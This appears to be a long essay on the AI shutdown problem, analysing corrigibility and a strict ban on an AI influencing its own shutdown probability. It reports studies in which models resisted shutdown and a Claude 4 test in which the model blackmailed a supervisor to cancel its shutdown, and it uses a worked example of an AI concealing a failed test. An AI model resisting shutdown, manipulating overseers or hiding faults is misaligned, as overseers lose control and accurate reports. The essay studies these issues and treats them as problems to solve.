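# Paralysis when every available action shifts an AI's shutdown probability

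## What would it mean to forbid an AI to influence its own shutdown?

The shutdown problem is how to build an artificial agent that does useful work and still lets people switch it off. A game-playing program doesn't pose this problem because it has no model of being switched off and no way to prevent it. A more capable agent might disable its off switch, copy itself to another server or talk its overseers out of using the switch, and many goals would give it a reason to. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid shutdown because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off. One proposed remedy is an absolute rule that the agent must not influence whether its overseers shut it down, whatever good the influence might do. But almost anything an agent does might affect what its overseers decide, so a strict reading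 of the rule would leave it nothing useful to do.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the problem its usual form in *Corrigibility*. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, which involves at least four requirements. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least tell the programmers. And it must preserve their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Thornley (2024) uses a shorter list in *The shutdown problem*: the agent shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues goals competently. The third requirement rules out agents that could meet the first two by never doing anything. Thornley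 includes it because, if the only agents that people can shut down are useless, developers may build useful ones that people can't shut down.

### Why a prohibition and not a goal

The obvious approach is to write the right attitude to the button into the agent's goal. Soares and colleagues show how this goes wrong for an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the agent scores *c* if the programmers press the button and it shuts down, and *v* if they do not press it and it carries on with its task. Some manipulative act would cost it χ in task value and lower the probability of a press by δ. If *q* is the probability of no press when the agent behaves normally, manipulation has the higher expected utility whenever

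δ(*v* − χ − *c*) > *q*χ.

Let *v* be 100 and *c* be 50, and let the act cost 1 and lower the probability of a press from 0.30 to 0.10. The left side is then 0.20 × 49 = 9.8 and the right side is 0.70 × 1 = 0.7, so the agent manipulates. A higher *c* removes that incentive, but if *c* is too high, the agent gains by getting itself shut down, and Soares and colleagues point out that it might deliberately do something harmful to make that happen. The programmers need an exact balance between the two cases. They can find it in a toy model with a few known payoffs, but keeping it in a working agent is harder. Thornley proves related results for a wider class of agents.

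A penalty for manipulation does not solve this problem. A large enough gain outweighs any finite penalty. Soares and colleagues also object that the agent would still have a reason to look for ways to influence the programmers' beliefs that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception.

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) drops the assumption that the agent must maximise expected value. Absolutists in moral philosophy hold that no number of cured headaches could justify a killing, and Barrington proposes building AI systems whose duties work the same way. His agent prefers that the shutdown button stay unpressed, but it has a duty not to interfere with the pressing and a second duty to comply once the button is pressed. Both duties have lexical priority over its other aims, so the agent compares its options by duty first and considers their value only when duty leaves a tie (Barrington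 loosens this for small risks). Designers no longer have to balance payoffs, because the agent's preference for staying on never competes with its duties.

Soares and colleagues had warned against designs of roughly this kind eight years earlier. They think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot, and compare this to fixing a toaster design that would burn the bread by adding a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil. Barrington partly agrees. His agent would be motivated to look for loopholes, so its makers would have to specify its duties precisely and train them in properly. Thornley doubts that they could. Training against known methods of manipulating the button may produce a few specific aversions instead of a general one, and the aversion may be too weak to hold when manipulation offers an unprecedented gain. True lexical priority would by definition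 make the aversion strong enough, but it would not make it general, and no one yet knows how to check that training has produced such priority.

There is also a more basic matter, which would remain if the training went perfectly, and that is what exactly the duty forbids.

### Obeying an instruction and leaving it alone

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also arrive at lexical priority, but they give it to heeding the shutdown instruction. In their model, an AI learns what a person wants from the preferences she expresses. If the value of heeding a shutdown instruction is simply added to the value of completing the task, a valuable enough task can make it best to evade shutdown. They therefore make two changes. First, the preference about shutdown depends on what the person has said: she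 prefers shutdown if she says "shut down", and prefers the AI to stay on if she says the opposite. Second, the gap in value between obeying and evading becomes infinitely large compared with anything at stake in the task. Ordinary numbers cannot express such a gap, since enough small gains always add up to more than one large loss, so they use lexicographic utilities. These are lists of numbers compared entry by entry, as words are ordered letter by letter in a dictionary. The shutdown instruction takes the first entry and the task a later one.

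This works for an instruction that has already arrived. But an AI could always comply with the first entry and still prevent the instruction from being given. Barrington is therefore right to list obeying an instruction and not influencing whether the overseers give it as separate duties.

*Human Control* (2023) distinguishes obedience from influence with a causal diagram, a chain of five nodes: a first decision by the AI, the human's response, a second decision by the AI, whether the AI shuts down, and how well things turn out for the human. Obedience concerns only the second decision, whereas the AI influences the human through the first. In a long task, the second decision is whichever one the AI is currently making, and the first is everything it decided before then.

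The duty to obey a shutdown instruction is therefore easy to satisfy. It applies only once an instruction arrives, and then it requires one thing, which the AI can do. A duty not to influence the instruction applies to everything the AI does beforehand, including its ordinary work, so only this second duty could leave the AI with no permissible action.

### What experiments have measured

Most of the experimental evidence on shutdown concerns what a model does after it learns that a shutdown is coming. In the best-known study, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a script. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the script would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown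 problem* that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of runs. Benavoli and colleagues note that most models in the study resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, although models are supposed to rank these above the user's.

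The interpretability team at Google DeepMind built a similar environment to find out why. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) used a stricter measure, counting any response other than an immediate request for the next task as non-compliance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 episodes. It complied in 84 per cent when told in advance to allow a shutdown, and in 100 per cent when the instructions made clear that shutdown took precedence over the maths. It also complied every time when told that a newer model would replace it, and when the shutdown came after it had handed in its answers. The clarified wording worked equally well on o3 and o4-mini, over 500 samples each. The team concludes that the models were confused about which instruction took precedence, and that the environment offers little evidence of a drive to survive.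 It does not claim that its wording would work elsewhere, and the original researchers' clarified prompts did worse in its environment too.

That conclusion seems right, but the shutdown problem remains. The theory predicts that even an agent with no survival drive will resist shutdown if it has a task to finish, such as a set of maths problems. Clear instructions do seem to resolve most of the conflict in models of that generation.

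*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven later models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 27B. The researchers inserted a shutdown request at various points in recorded coding sessions and gave the model a way to check the request's signature. Over 63,000 trials, models refused or evaded the request 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of coding tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in recorded conversations with developers. Qwen had the worst single result, at 11.7 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 per cent in any setting. Some models kept working even after the check had confirmed the request. In one case, Kimi K3 did so because it had finished its fix but not yet submitted it. Without the signature check, non-compliance mostly rose, reaching 47.5 per cent for Qwen and 23 per cent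 for Fable 5 on the harder tasks, though some of that may be healthy suspicion. When the researchers planted fake shutdown requests in the data, Fable 5 stopped for 1 in 32 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 26 in 32. These results don't establish a clear trend from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6, because the two studies differ in nearly everything.

Biyani and colleagues say that they test compliance with shutdown requests, not prevention of them, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score. Schlatter and colleagues come a little closer to testing prevention, since tampering with a script blocks an impending shutdown, but there too the decision to shut down has already been made. A test by Anthropic that Thorstad recounts shows an attempt to change the decision itself. Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five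 o'clock and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Blackmail is an easy case for any rule, but a rule against all influence also has to cover the hard cases.

### The influence ban

Let S be the event that the overseers shut the AI down, and let *a* be something the AI might do. Write P(S|do(*a*)) for the shutdown probability, the probability of S if the AI does *a*. The "do", a piece of notation from causal modelling, means that only the effects of the action count. An AI may have gone silent because its server is failing, and the overseers may be about to switch that server off in any case. The silence would then be good evidence of a coming shutdown without being a cause of it. Next, choose a baseline *b*, the shutdown probability from which to measure changes. The shift that an action produces is

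*s*(*a*) = P(S|do(*a*)) − *b*,

and the influence ban permits an action only if *s*(*a*) = 0. The ban has lexical priority, so no benefit can buy an exception. In this strict form it also takes no notice of how large a shift is, or of how the shift comes about.

The ban works best in Thornley's own model, where the agent has three options, called Leave, Prevent and Cause. The agent expects the button to be pressed with probability *g* if it leaves the button alone, a lower probability *f* if it tries to prevent the press, and a higher probability *h* if it tries to cause one. If *g* is the baseline, the ban correctly permits only Leave, because the other two options shift the probability. But unlike in actual jobs, one option in the model is already marked as leaving the button alone, and the agent has no other work to choose between.

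In this example, an AI writes and maintains software. Its overseers review it every Friday, then either let it run for another week or shut it down. This week it has found a fault in the code, and one of its tests has failed. It has four options, with the following stipulated probabilities.

| What the AI does before the review | Shutdown probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 |
| Sends a plain, accurate report | 0.10 |
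| Repairs the fault and reports | 0.06 |
| Conceals the failed test | 0.02 |

An AI that produces nothing looks broken, or at least not worth its running costs. An accurate report reassures the overseers, a repair reassures them more, and a record that omits the failed test reassures them most. Before the AI acts, the overseers put the probability that they will shut it down at 0.12. They might reach that figure by averaging the shutdown probabilities for the four actions, weighted by how likely they think the AI is to take each one: 20 per cent for doing nothing, 40 per cent for sending the accurate report, 30 per cent for making the repair and 10 per cent for concealing the test.

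The ban exists to stop actions like concealing the failed test. But the honest report and the repair also lower the shutdown probability. Soares and colleagues noticed a similar problem with their own formal description of manipulation. An agent that makes an extra effort to make a new subsystem corrigible, and so convinces its programmers that it is corrigible itself, fits the description even though it manipulates nobody.

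Before anyone could apply the ban to Friday's review, they would have to settle some things the formula leaves open, most obviously the baseline, *b*. If *b* is the shutdown probability when the AI does nothing, the plain report has a shift of −0.20 and doing nothing has a shift of zero. If *b* is the overseers' forecast, the report's shift shrinks to −0.02, but doing nothing has a shift of +0.18 and so violates the ban. Both baselines are defensible, because either the AI's inaction or the overseers' expectations could be treated as the natural state of affairs.

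What the ban forbids also depends on the kind of probability it refers to. Thornley states that his *f*, *g* and *h* are the agent's own beliefs. One could instead mean chance, which is how likely a shutdown is given the actual state of the world, whatever anybody believes. The figures in the table can stand for either, but the two can easily differ. Suppose one overseer has privately resolved to end the project if this week's report mentions the payments system. The chance of shutdown after such a report is then close to 1, while the AI's credence, its own estimate from the evidence it has, remains at 0.10. If the ban concerns chance, whether the AI complies depends on facts it has no way of knowing. The AI can follow a ban that concerns credence, but if it understands its overseers poorly, it could conceal the failed test, sincerely expect this to make no difference, and stay within the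 rule.

The last choice is whether the ban covers raising the probability as well as lowering it. Soares and colleagues and Thornley want both covered, because an agent might misbehave in order to get switched off. Thorstad drops the requirement that an agent should not cause shutdown requests, because he does not assume it is wrong for an AI to encourage its own shutdown when continuing to run would lead to catastrophe. He has a point, because under the original criteria for corrigibility, an agent should tell its programmers when a safety measure breaks, and that news may well lead them to shut it down. A ban only on lowering the probability would permit any action with *s*(*a*) ≥ 0, including such warnings. It would also make idleness acceptable again when the baseline is the overseers' forecast. It would still forbid the accurate report, which lowers the shutdown probability relative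 to either baseline.

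## Why would almost every action change whether the AI is shut down?

The objection to the influence ban rests on the factual premise that nearly anything an AI does will change its shutdown probability. In the Friday-review example, this was true of every option only by stipulation. In practice, an action may change the probability because overseers judge the AI by it, because it alters the timing of other events, or because it causes a very slight physical disturbance that grows.

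### The overseers' judgement

Overseers are supposed to react to what an AI does, and they wouldn't be supervising it if nothing it produced could affect their decision to shut it down. Thorstad notes that a natural reply to fears about dangerous AI is that people could shut down an agent that misbehaves. This reply works only if misbehaviour makes shutdown more likely, which means that good behaviour makes it less likely.

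Silence also affects the decision, as in the Friday review, and smaller choices can too. Overseers may read only half of a long report, and answering a question from the AI takes the engineer ten minutes, which she may hold against the system. These effects vary enormously in size, and some actions have none. For example, the overseers will probably never notice which of two equally good names the AI picks for a variable.

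### Timing

Suppose the engineer who oversees the AI has a meeting at ten. If a report arrives at 9:58, she reads it before the meeting. If it arrives a minute or two later, she reads it at eleven, after a customer's complaint about another system has put her in a bad mood, and she may judge the same report differently.

People's days are full of thresholds, such as the start of a meeting or the departure of a train, so a minute's delay usually makes no difference but occasionally makes a difference of an hour. This argument rests on ordinary experience, and we can't use it to estimate how often such a delay would change a shutdown decision.

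### Physical disturbances

Even an action that seems to avoid both of these routes can disturb its surroundings. If an AI did the same calculation in a different order and delivered the same answer at the same moment, its processor would still draw a slightly different current and warm the surrounding air slightly differently. The claim is that such a disturbance eventually grows until it changes the weather, then the traffic, then what people do all day.

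The idea comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied systems that follow fixed laws, stay within bounds and never settle into a repeating pattern. He showed that their motion is in general unstable: two states that differ imperceptibly may evolve into considerably different ones. Nothing random has to happen along the way. One of his illustrations is a rule for numbers between 0 and 1. If the number is below one half, double it, and if it is above one half, double it and subtract the result from 2. Two starting numbers that differ by a tiny amount ε will differ by 2ᵏε after *k* steps, for as long as the difference stays small. When growth is continuous, the corresponding formula is

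*E*(*t*) = *E*₀ · 2^(*t*/τ),

where *E*₀ is the initial difference, *t* is the time elapsed and τ is the doubling time.

Suppose a disturbance starts at one ten-billionth of the largest possible difference between two weather patterns. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, 33 doublings would bring it to 86 per cent of that maximum. Growth actually slows before then, because two weather patterns can't become more unlike than two patterns picked at random. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, represented this slowing with the equation d*E*/d*t* = *aE* − *aE*², where *E* is the difference as a fraction of its maximum and *a* is the growth rate of small differences. Under this equation, the disturbance reaches about half its maximum in the time 33 doublings would take at the initial rate.

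In 1963 Lorenz wrote that this could take a few days or a few centuries in the atmosphere. Researchers have since estimated the doubling time by running weather models from slightly different starting points. For his 1982 estimate, Lorenz used forecasts that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had already made for a hundred days from 1 December 1980. Its one-day and two-day forecasts for the same date differed slightly, so he could track how the difference grew as the model ran. His 1982 paper also reports the earlier estimates in the table below. The last row comes from *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), which measured error growth in machine-learning weather models.

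| Model | Doubling time | Time for 33 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz's model with 28 variables, 1965 | 4 days | 132 days |
| Early global circulation models, 1966 | 5 days | 165 days |
| Nine-level model with moisture, 1969 | 3 days | 99 days |
| ECMWF forecasting model, 1982 | 2.4 days | 79 days |
| AI weather models, 2026 | 33–37 hours | 45–51 days |

By these figures, a tiny disturbance would take between six weeks and five and a half months to change the weather completely. But the figures are for large weather systems, and small ones behave differently.

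### Why small disturbances grow faster

According to *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026), errors double in five days in large-scale circulation but in a few minutes in structures the size of a thunderstorm. An error in small eddies soon upsets the somewhat larger eddies around them, which then upset larger ones. Lorenz modelled this process in 1969. In one of his experiments, which Durran and Weyn (2016) replot, the error at first affects only motions 38 metres across, then spreads to larger scales over minutes, hours and days.

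A short calculation shows the consequence. According to ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), a set of lecture slides, the time an error needs to pass from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large is proportional to *L*^(3/2)/√*K*, where *L* is the size of the eddies and *K* measures the energy in motions of that size. Lorenz assumed that *K* grows as *L*^(5/3), which makes the time proportional to *L*^(2/3). Each step therefore takes about 0.63 times as long as the next one up. If the last and largest step takes a time *T*, the whole climb takes

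*T*(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) ≈ 2.7*T*,

however small the eddies in which the error begins. With a last step of five days, the total would be about thirteen and a half days. In the 1963 picture, by contrast, halving a disturbance always delays its full effect by one more doubling time, so a small enough disturbance could take as long as one likes.

Lorenz's conclusion is better supported than the model he drew it from. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, report that meteorologists widely accept the theory but object to the model, mainly because it combines equations for two-dimensional flow with an energy spectrum that doesn't suit them. However, *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) reports the opposite behavior in simulated two-dimensional flow, where interactions among many small motions make the large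 ones more predictable.

Full weather models provide better evidence. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used ECMWF's operational model, with a grid spacing of about 9 kilometres. They ran ten 20-day simulations from each of six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one set, the starting states differed by as much as the uncertainty left by real measurements. In the other, they differed by a tenth of that, which is 1 per cent of the error energy. The simulations became as different as randomly chosen weather after 10–12 days in the first set and 14–15 days in the second, so removing 99 per cent of the initial error energy delayed this by only three to five days. One of the nearly identical runs predicted slightly above-normal temperatures in northern Europe on a day when the region was actually in a severe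 cold spell.

The growth of the differences closely fitted the equation

dε/d*t* = (*a*ε + *b*)(1 − ε),

in which ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum, *a* is the growth rate of large-scale errors and *b* represents error arriving from small scales. When ε is tiny, *a*ε is negligible and the error grows at the rate *b*, whatever its initial size. Zhang and colleagues used the fitted equation to see what would happen if the initial error were only one part in ten billion, and gained almost no extra time. So the disturbance in the worked case would take about two weeks to change the weather, not months. That last result extrapolates from a fitted curve, since they didn't simulate so small an error. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, do show two physics-based models in which the smallest disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within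 a day or two.

### Is two weeks the right figure?

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute the two-week limit. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, until its forecasts matched the observed weather. Across 732 start times in 2020, this reduced the average error at ten days by 86 per cent. In a subset of 61 cases, optimised over a longer period, the forecasts kept some skill to 33 days.

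GraphCast's long forecasts are weak evidence that a small disturbance in real air would fade. Vonich and Hakim used the weather that followed to find the right starting conditions, and their version of GraphCast has a one-degree grid, which is too coarse to represent small storms. Hassanzadeh and colleagues find that AI weather models as a group fail to reproduce the rapid growth of small disturbances, and trace this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. When they ran a version of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, in one-hour steps instead of 24-hour steps, small disturbances grew much faster and forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. Even if GraphCast's forecasts were right about the limit of predictability, a disturbance would still change the weather, but in a month instead of a fortnight.

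Small differences matter under the influence ban even if, as another objection holds, butterflies hardly matter to forecasters. Durran and Gingrich (2014) argue that errors in large-scale measurements may often limit regional forecasts more than anything that spreads up from the smallest scales. But the ban compares two futures that are identical except for what the AI did, so there is no larger measurement error between them to obscure the small difference.

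Much less evidence supports the step from weather to shutdown. A different storm could plausibly delay different commuters and change who attends a review, but none of these simulations includes commuters, and any estimate of how long a changed storm would take to change an office decision is a guess.

### A different future, a different chance, a different credence

These routes can support three claims that people often confuse: that an action changes which future occurs, that it changes the chance of shutdown, and that it changes the AI's credence in shutdown. Suppose the AI could write either "One test failed, and I have repaired the fault" or "I have repaired a fault that made one test fail" in its Friday report. The content is the same, and the AI has no reason to think the overseers would prefer either wording, so its credence in shutdown is 0.10 for both.

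Now suppose the wording does matter. The engineer's phone shows only the first few words of each message. If she sees "One test failed", she opens the log, finds an older problem and has the AI shut down. If she sees "I have repaired", she moves on to the next message.

| | "One test failed…" | "I have repaired…" |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Shutdown | No shutdown |
| Chance of shutdown, if present facts settle her reaction | 1 | 0 |
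| The AI's credence in shutdown | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The outcome and the chance both differ here, but the credence does not. The outcome can also differ while the chance stays the same. If a truly random process decided whether to shut the AI down, with a chance of 0.10 under either wording of the report, the AI might be shut down after one wording when it would have survived the other, only because the random draw came out differently.

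The weather studies mainly concern which future occurs, not how likely each future is. After 15 days, each of Zhang and colleagues' simulations was nearly indistinguishable from a random sample of the weather for that time of year. Two different actions by an AI would therefore lead to different weather, but they would hardly change how likely a snowstorm is to keep a sceptical overseer at home.

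There are two ways to argue that an action changes the chance of shutdown. One is to define chance relative to every present fact and assume that those facts settle the future. Every chance is then 0 or 1, so any action that changes whether the AI is shut down moves the chance from one to the other. The other is to argue that two actions never leave the chance exactly the same. This is plausible because the chance depends on thousands of unconnected details, so an exact match would be a coincidence. But nobody has measured such a shift, and it may be far too small to measure. It matters only because the strict ban on shifting the chance has no minimum size.

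Neither argument shows that the AI's credence in being shut down changes with its action. An AI that can't tell which of two wordings is riskier may reasonably assign both the same probability of shutdown. The exception is cluelessness, where the AI has no adequate basis for any comparison. Its credence does differ between actions when it can foresee a reaction, as when it chooses between reporting a failed test and concealing one. Credences therefore change mainly because overseers judge the AI's actions directly.

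### How far the premise holds

The effect of an action depends heavily on how long before the shutdown decision it happens. If the AI reorders a calculation on Monday and the review is on Friday, the weather can hardly carry the effect to the review. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, features smaller than 200 kilometres across lost all resemblance within three days, so the reordering might change whether a local shower falls. Features approaching 1,000 kilometres took up to ten days. The content or timing of a report on Monday could still affect Friday's decision directly, but for actions nobody sees, the premise that almost every action changes the chance of shutdown is weak over a few days.

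It is also weak when the decision has already been made. Suppose the owners have signed a contract to replace the AI at the end of the month. Good work or a changed commute won't reopen the question, though news of a serious fault in the replacement might. But when the decision is close, very small influences can change the outcome. If two of five overseers favor shutdown, two oppose it and the fifth is undecided, the order in which she reads her messages could determine her vote.

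The premise becomes stronger over years, because disturbances have time to spread and lasting effects accumulate. Suppose the overseers shut the AI down with a probability of 0.010 each week, and a slightly worse reputation raises this to 0.011. The difference is a tenth of a percentage point in any one week, but over a year the shutdown probability rises from about 41 per cent to about 44 per cent. Over ten years it exceeds 99 per cent either way, and the reputation mostly affects when the shutdown happens. Anyone who claims that an action changes whether the AI is shut down therefore has to specify by what date.

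Given enough time, nearly every action changes which future occurs, at least in its details. It is reasonable to think that nearly every action also changes the chance of shutdown by some amount, because two actions are unlikely to give exactly equal chances, though this isn't based on measurement. But it doesn't follow that nearly every action changes *whether* the AI is shut down. Suppose two actions lead to futures so different that shutdown in one is independent of shutdown in the other, and each has a 0.10 chance of shutdown. The probability that exactly one ends in shutdown is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18, so the shutdown decision is the same in the other 82 per cent of cases. If each chance is 0.50, the decisions differ half the time, and if it is 0.01, about 2 per cent of the time.

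## Why does a strict ban leave the AI nothing useful it may do?

The overseers' ordinary reactions to the AI's work are enough to raise the objection to the influence ban, as the Friday review shows, even without storms or delayed trains.

### From the ban to paralysis

The ban permits an action only if its shift is zero. The table gives the size of each shift, ignoring its direction, for both baselines.

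| What the AI does (shutdown probability) | Shift from the null action (*b* = 0.30) | Shift from the forecast (*b* = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (0.30) | 0 | 0.18 |
| Sends a plain, accurate report (0.10) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Repairs the fault and reports (0.06) | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Conceals the failed test (0.02) | 0.28 | 0.10 |

If shifts in shutdown probability are measured against doing nothing, then doing nothing has a shift of zero by definition. Every other option has a nonzero shift, so the ban permits only doing nothing. The AI must leave the fault alone even if it is about to erase a customer's records.

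If the forecast is the baseline, none of the four options has a shift of zero, so the ban permits nothing. Other figures would usually give the same result, because the forecast is an average of the options' shutdown probabilities, and an average of different numbers usually equals none of them. If the overseers were certain which option the AI would choose, the forecast would equal that option's probability and the ban would permit only that option. It could be sending the plain report, at 0.10, or concealing the failed test, at 0.02.

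Requiring the smallest possible shift, instead of no shift, would always leave the AI something it may do, but the AI would consider value only when two options tie for the smallest shift. With the null action as the baseline, it would still do nothing. With the forecast as the baseline, it would send the plain report, even if the report were worth 10 to the overseers and the repair 10,000.

Two options almost never have exactly the same chance of leading to shutdown, and the AI gives them the same credence only when it expects both to leave the overseers equally inclined to shut it down. An improvement that the overseers would notice and care about breaks the tie. So the AI could write better code as long as it expected nobody to find out, but it could never use its task to choose between options when the difference mattered to the people reviewing it.

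The smallest-shift rule can also require the behavior the ban was meant to prevent. Measured from the forecast, concealing the failed test shifts the shutdown probability by 0.10, while doing nothing shifts it by 0.18. If the AI could only choose between those two, the rule would require it to conceal the test.

### The same problem for absolute moral rules

Moral philosophers know this problem from rules such as an absolute prohibition on killing. The prohibition doesn't specify how large a risk of killing people may take, and even driving to the supermarket carries some risk. The influence ban raises the same question. If the AI's report lowers the shutdown probability from 0.30 to 0.10, there is at least a 0.20 probability that it prevents a shutdown that would have happened if the AI had done nothing. So if a rule against changing the overseers' decision covers every risk of changing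 it, the rule forbids every action that shifts the shutdown probability at all. This argument works even if the agent can foresee everything that matters, unlike the argument by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that deontologists must do as little as possible.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks what an absolutist should think about an action that, given the agent's evidence, has some probability of being the forbidden kind. He finds three answers worth considering and thinks each has a serious problem.

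An absolutist could forbid the action whenever *p* is above zero. But anything a person does has some small probability of breaking a promise she made years ago and has forgotten. If breaking a promise is absolutely wrong, this rule forbids her from doing anything. The strict influence ban likewise forbids everything the AI could do, because every available action shifts the probability of shutdown.

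An absolutist could instead forbid the action only when *p* is 1, but almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition would almost never apply. An AI under such a rule could conceal the failed test, because there would still be a 0.02 probability that the overseers shut it down. It could also try blackmail, since blackmail sometimes fails.

The remaining answer is to choose a threshold between 0 and 1 and forbid only the risks above it. Huemer objects that two actions could then each be permissible, whether or not the agent does the other, while doing both is forbidden. He thinks this violates a plausible principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". His main example is an absolute rule against knowingly punishing the innocent. Even if courts convict only when the probability that the defendant is innocent is below a thousandth of the threshold, over millions of trials they will almost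 certainly punish somebody innocent. If the threshold applies to all the trials together, it forbids nearly any system of criminal justice in a large society. If it applies only to the risks that a particular jury has taken, one jury might need to be 95 per cent sure of guilt while another needs to be 99 per cent sure, because the second has already convicted someone who had a 4 per cent chance of being innocent.

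Huemer's own solution is to give up lexical priority. If an action that is certain to violate a duty has a finite weight *W* against it, then an action with probability *p* of violating that duty has weight *pW* against it, which large enough benefits can outweigh. This is sensible for most moral duties, but for shutdown it brings back the finite penalty that Soares and colleagues rejected, which an AI will incur whenever it has enough to gain. Designers might still settle for a very large penalty, but they would no longer have an absolute ban.

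The problem arises for rights too. If everyone has a right that others not expose her to any risk of harm, a driver violates the rights of every pedestrian she passes. Holm (2016) addresses this difficulty in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, cites Holm in discussing a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. The doctor has three drugs that would cure him, with a 0.2, a 0.01 and a 0.00000001 probability of causing a fatal reaction. If every risk of killing is wrong, each of her options seems wrong, although she should obviously give the third drug. Similarly, if the influence ban were based on the overseers' right to decide without interference, and that right covered every risk of interference, an honest report would violate it just as a concealed test would.

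### Lee-Stronach's defence of lexical priority

Lee-Stronach (2018) argues in *Morality Under Risk* that critics have mostly attacked a bad model of lexical priority. In his example, an official is deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. Faster cars would please passengers but might kill careless pedestrians, and the official believes that no amount of passenger satisfaction could justify a death. He examines three problems she seems to face.

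The first is permissiveness. Critics usually represent her priorities by treating a death as infinitely bad. Any positive probability of an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, so if both speed limits carry some risk of a death, they have the same expected value. Expected value theory permits any option that no other option beats, so it permits both. Lee-Stronach therefore thinks "paralysis" is the wrong name for this result. If we treated any shift from the forecast as infinitely bad in the Friday review, all four of the AI's options would tie, and the AI would be permitted to conceal the failed test.

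He proposes replacing the infinite score with two finite ones and comparing them in order, starting with expected harm to pedestrians. Suppose there is a 0.05 probability that pedestrians will be careless, and this would give a harm score of −1,000 under the higher limit but −2 under the existing one. The expected scores are −50 and −0.1, so she keeps the existing limit, whereas with an infinite score the two options would tie because both are risky.

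But this leads to what he calls the low-risk problem. If raising the limit would make pedestrians much more alert, the probability of carelessness might be only 0.001, compared with 0.45 if the limit stays the same. The expected harm scores are then −1 for raising the limit and −0.9 for keeping it. The official must keep it because of a difference of 0.1, however much passengers would benefit from the change. The AI that must make its shift as small as possible is in the same position when it chooses a shift of 0.02 over one of 0.06. The philosopher Shelly Kagan described such an agent as "huddled in the corner, not daring to move", for fear of slightly raising the probability of killing someone.

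Lee-Stronach answers that the official should ignore a possibility if it is much less probable than the most likely alternative, for example if the odds are longer than 1 to 99. She then ignores the possibility that pedestrians will be careless under the higher limit, so the expected harm of raising the limit becomes zero and she may raise it. The cut-off can vary with the stakes, the quality of her information and how much time she has. The right cut-off is the one that would give the best expected results, by her own ordering of priorities, if she followed it as a general policy.

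A cut-off brings back the problem that Huemer raised, which Lee-Stronach calls agglomeration. Two possibilities may each be likely enough to consider even though their combination is not. The official might find it likely enough that pedestrians will be careful on weekdays, and likely enough that they will be careful at weekends, but not that they will be careful all week. She then seems to get opposite advice depending on whether she considers weekdays and weekends separately or together. Lee-Stronach replies that the official has described the possibilities badly. If she lists them fully (careful all week, on weekdays only, at weekends only, or never), she has one set of probabilities and one calculation to do.

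He gives a different reply when each risk is too small to consider but the total is not. The official must then decide whether she cares about the risk to particular people or the risk that anyone will die, and lexical priority by itself doesn't settle which. The reply is fair, but it means that a designer who wants to tolerate small shifts must still decide whether the tolerance applies to each action separately or to all the AI's actions combined.

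In a later article, *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that absolutist theories can't avoid the difficulty if they judge each action by its own risks alone, without regard to what else the agent could do. No such theory can at once give a verdict on every action, permit some risks, forbid others that fall short of certainty, and treat morally equivalent choices alike, because enough permissible risks can add up to one the theory forbids. A fixed limit on how much the AI may shift its shutdown probability is a rule of this sort, unless its designers have a principled reason to treat a series of small shifts differently from a single large one.

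### Who bears the risk?

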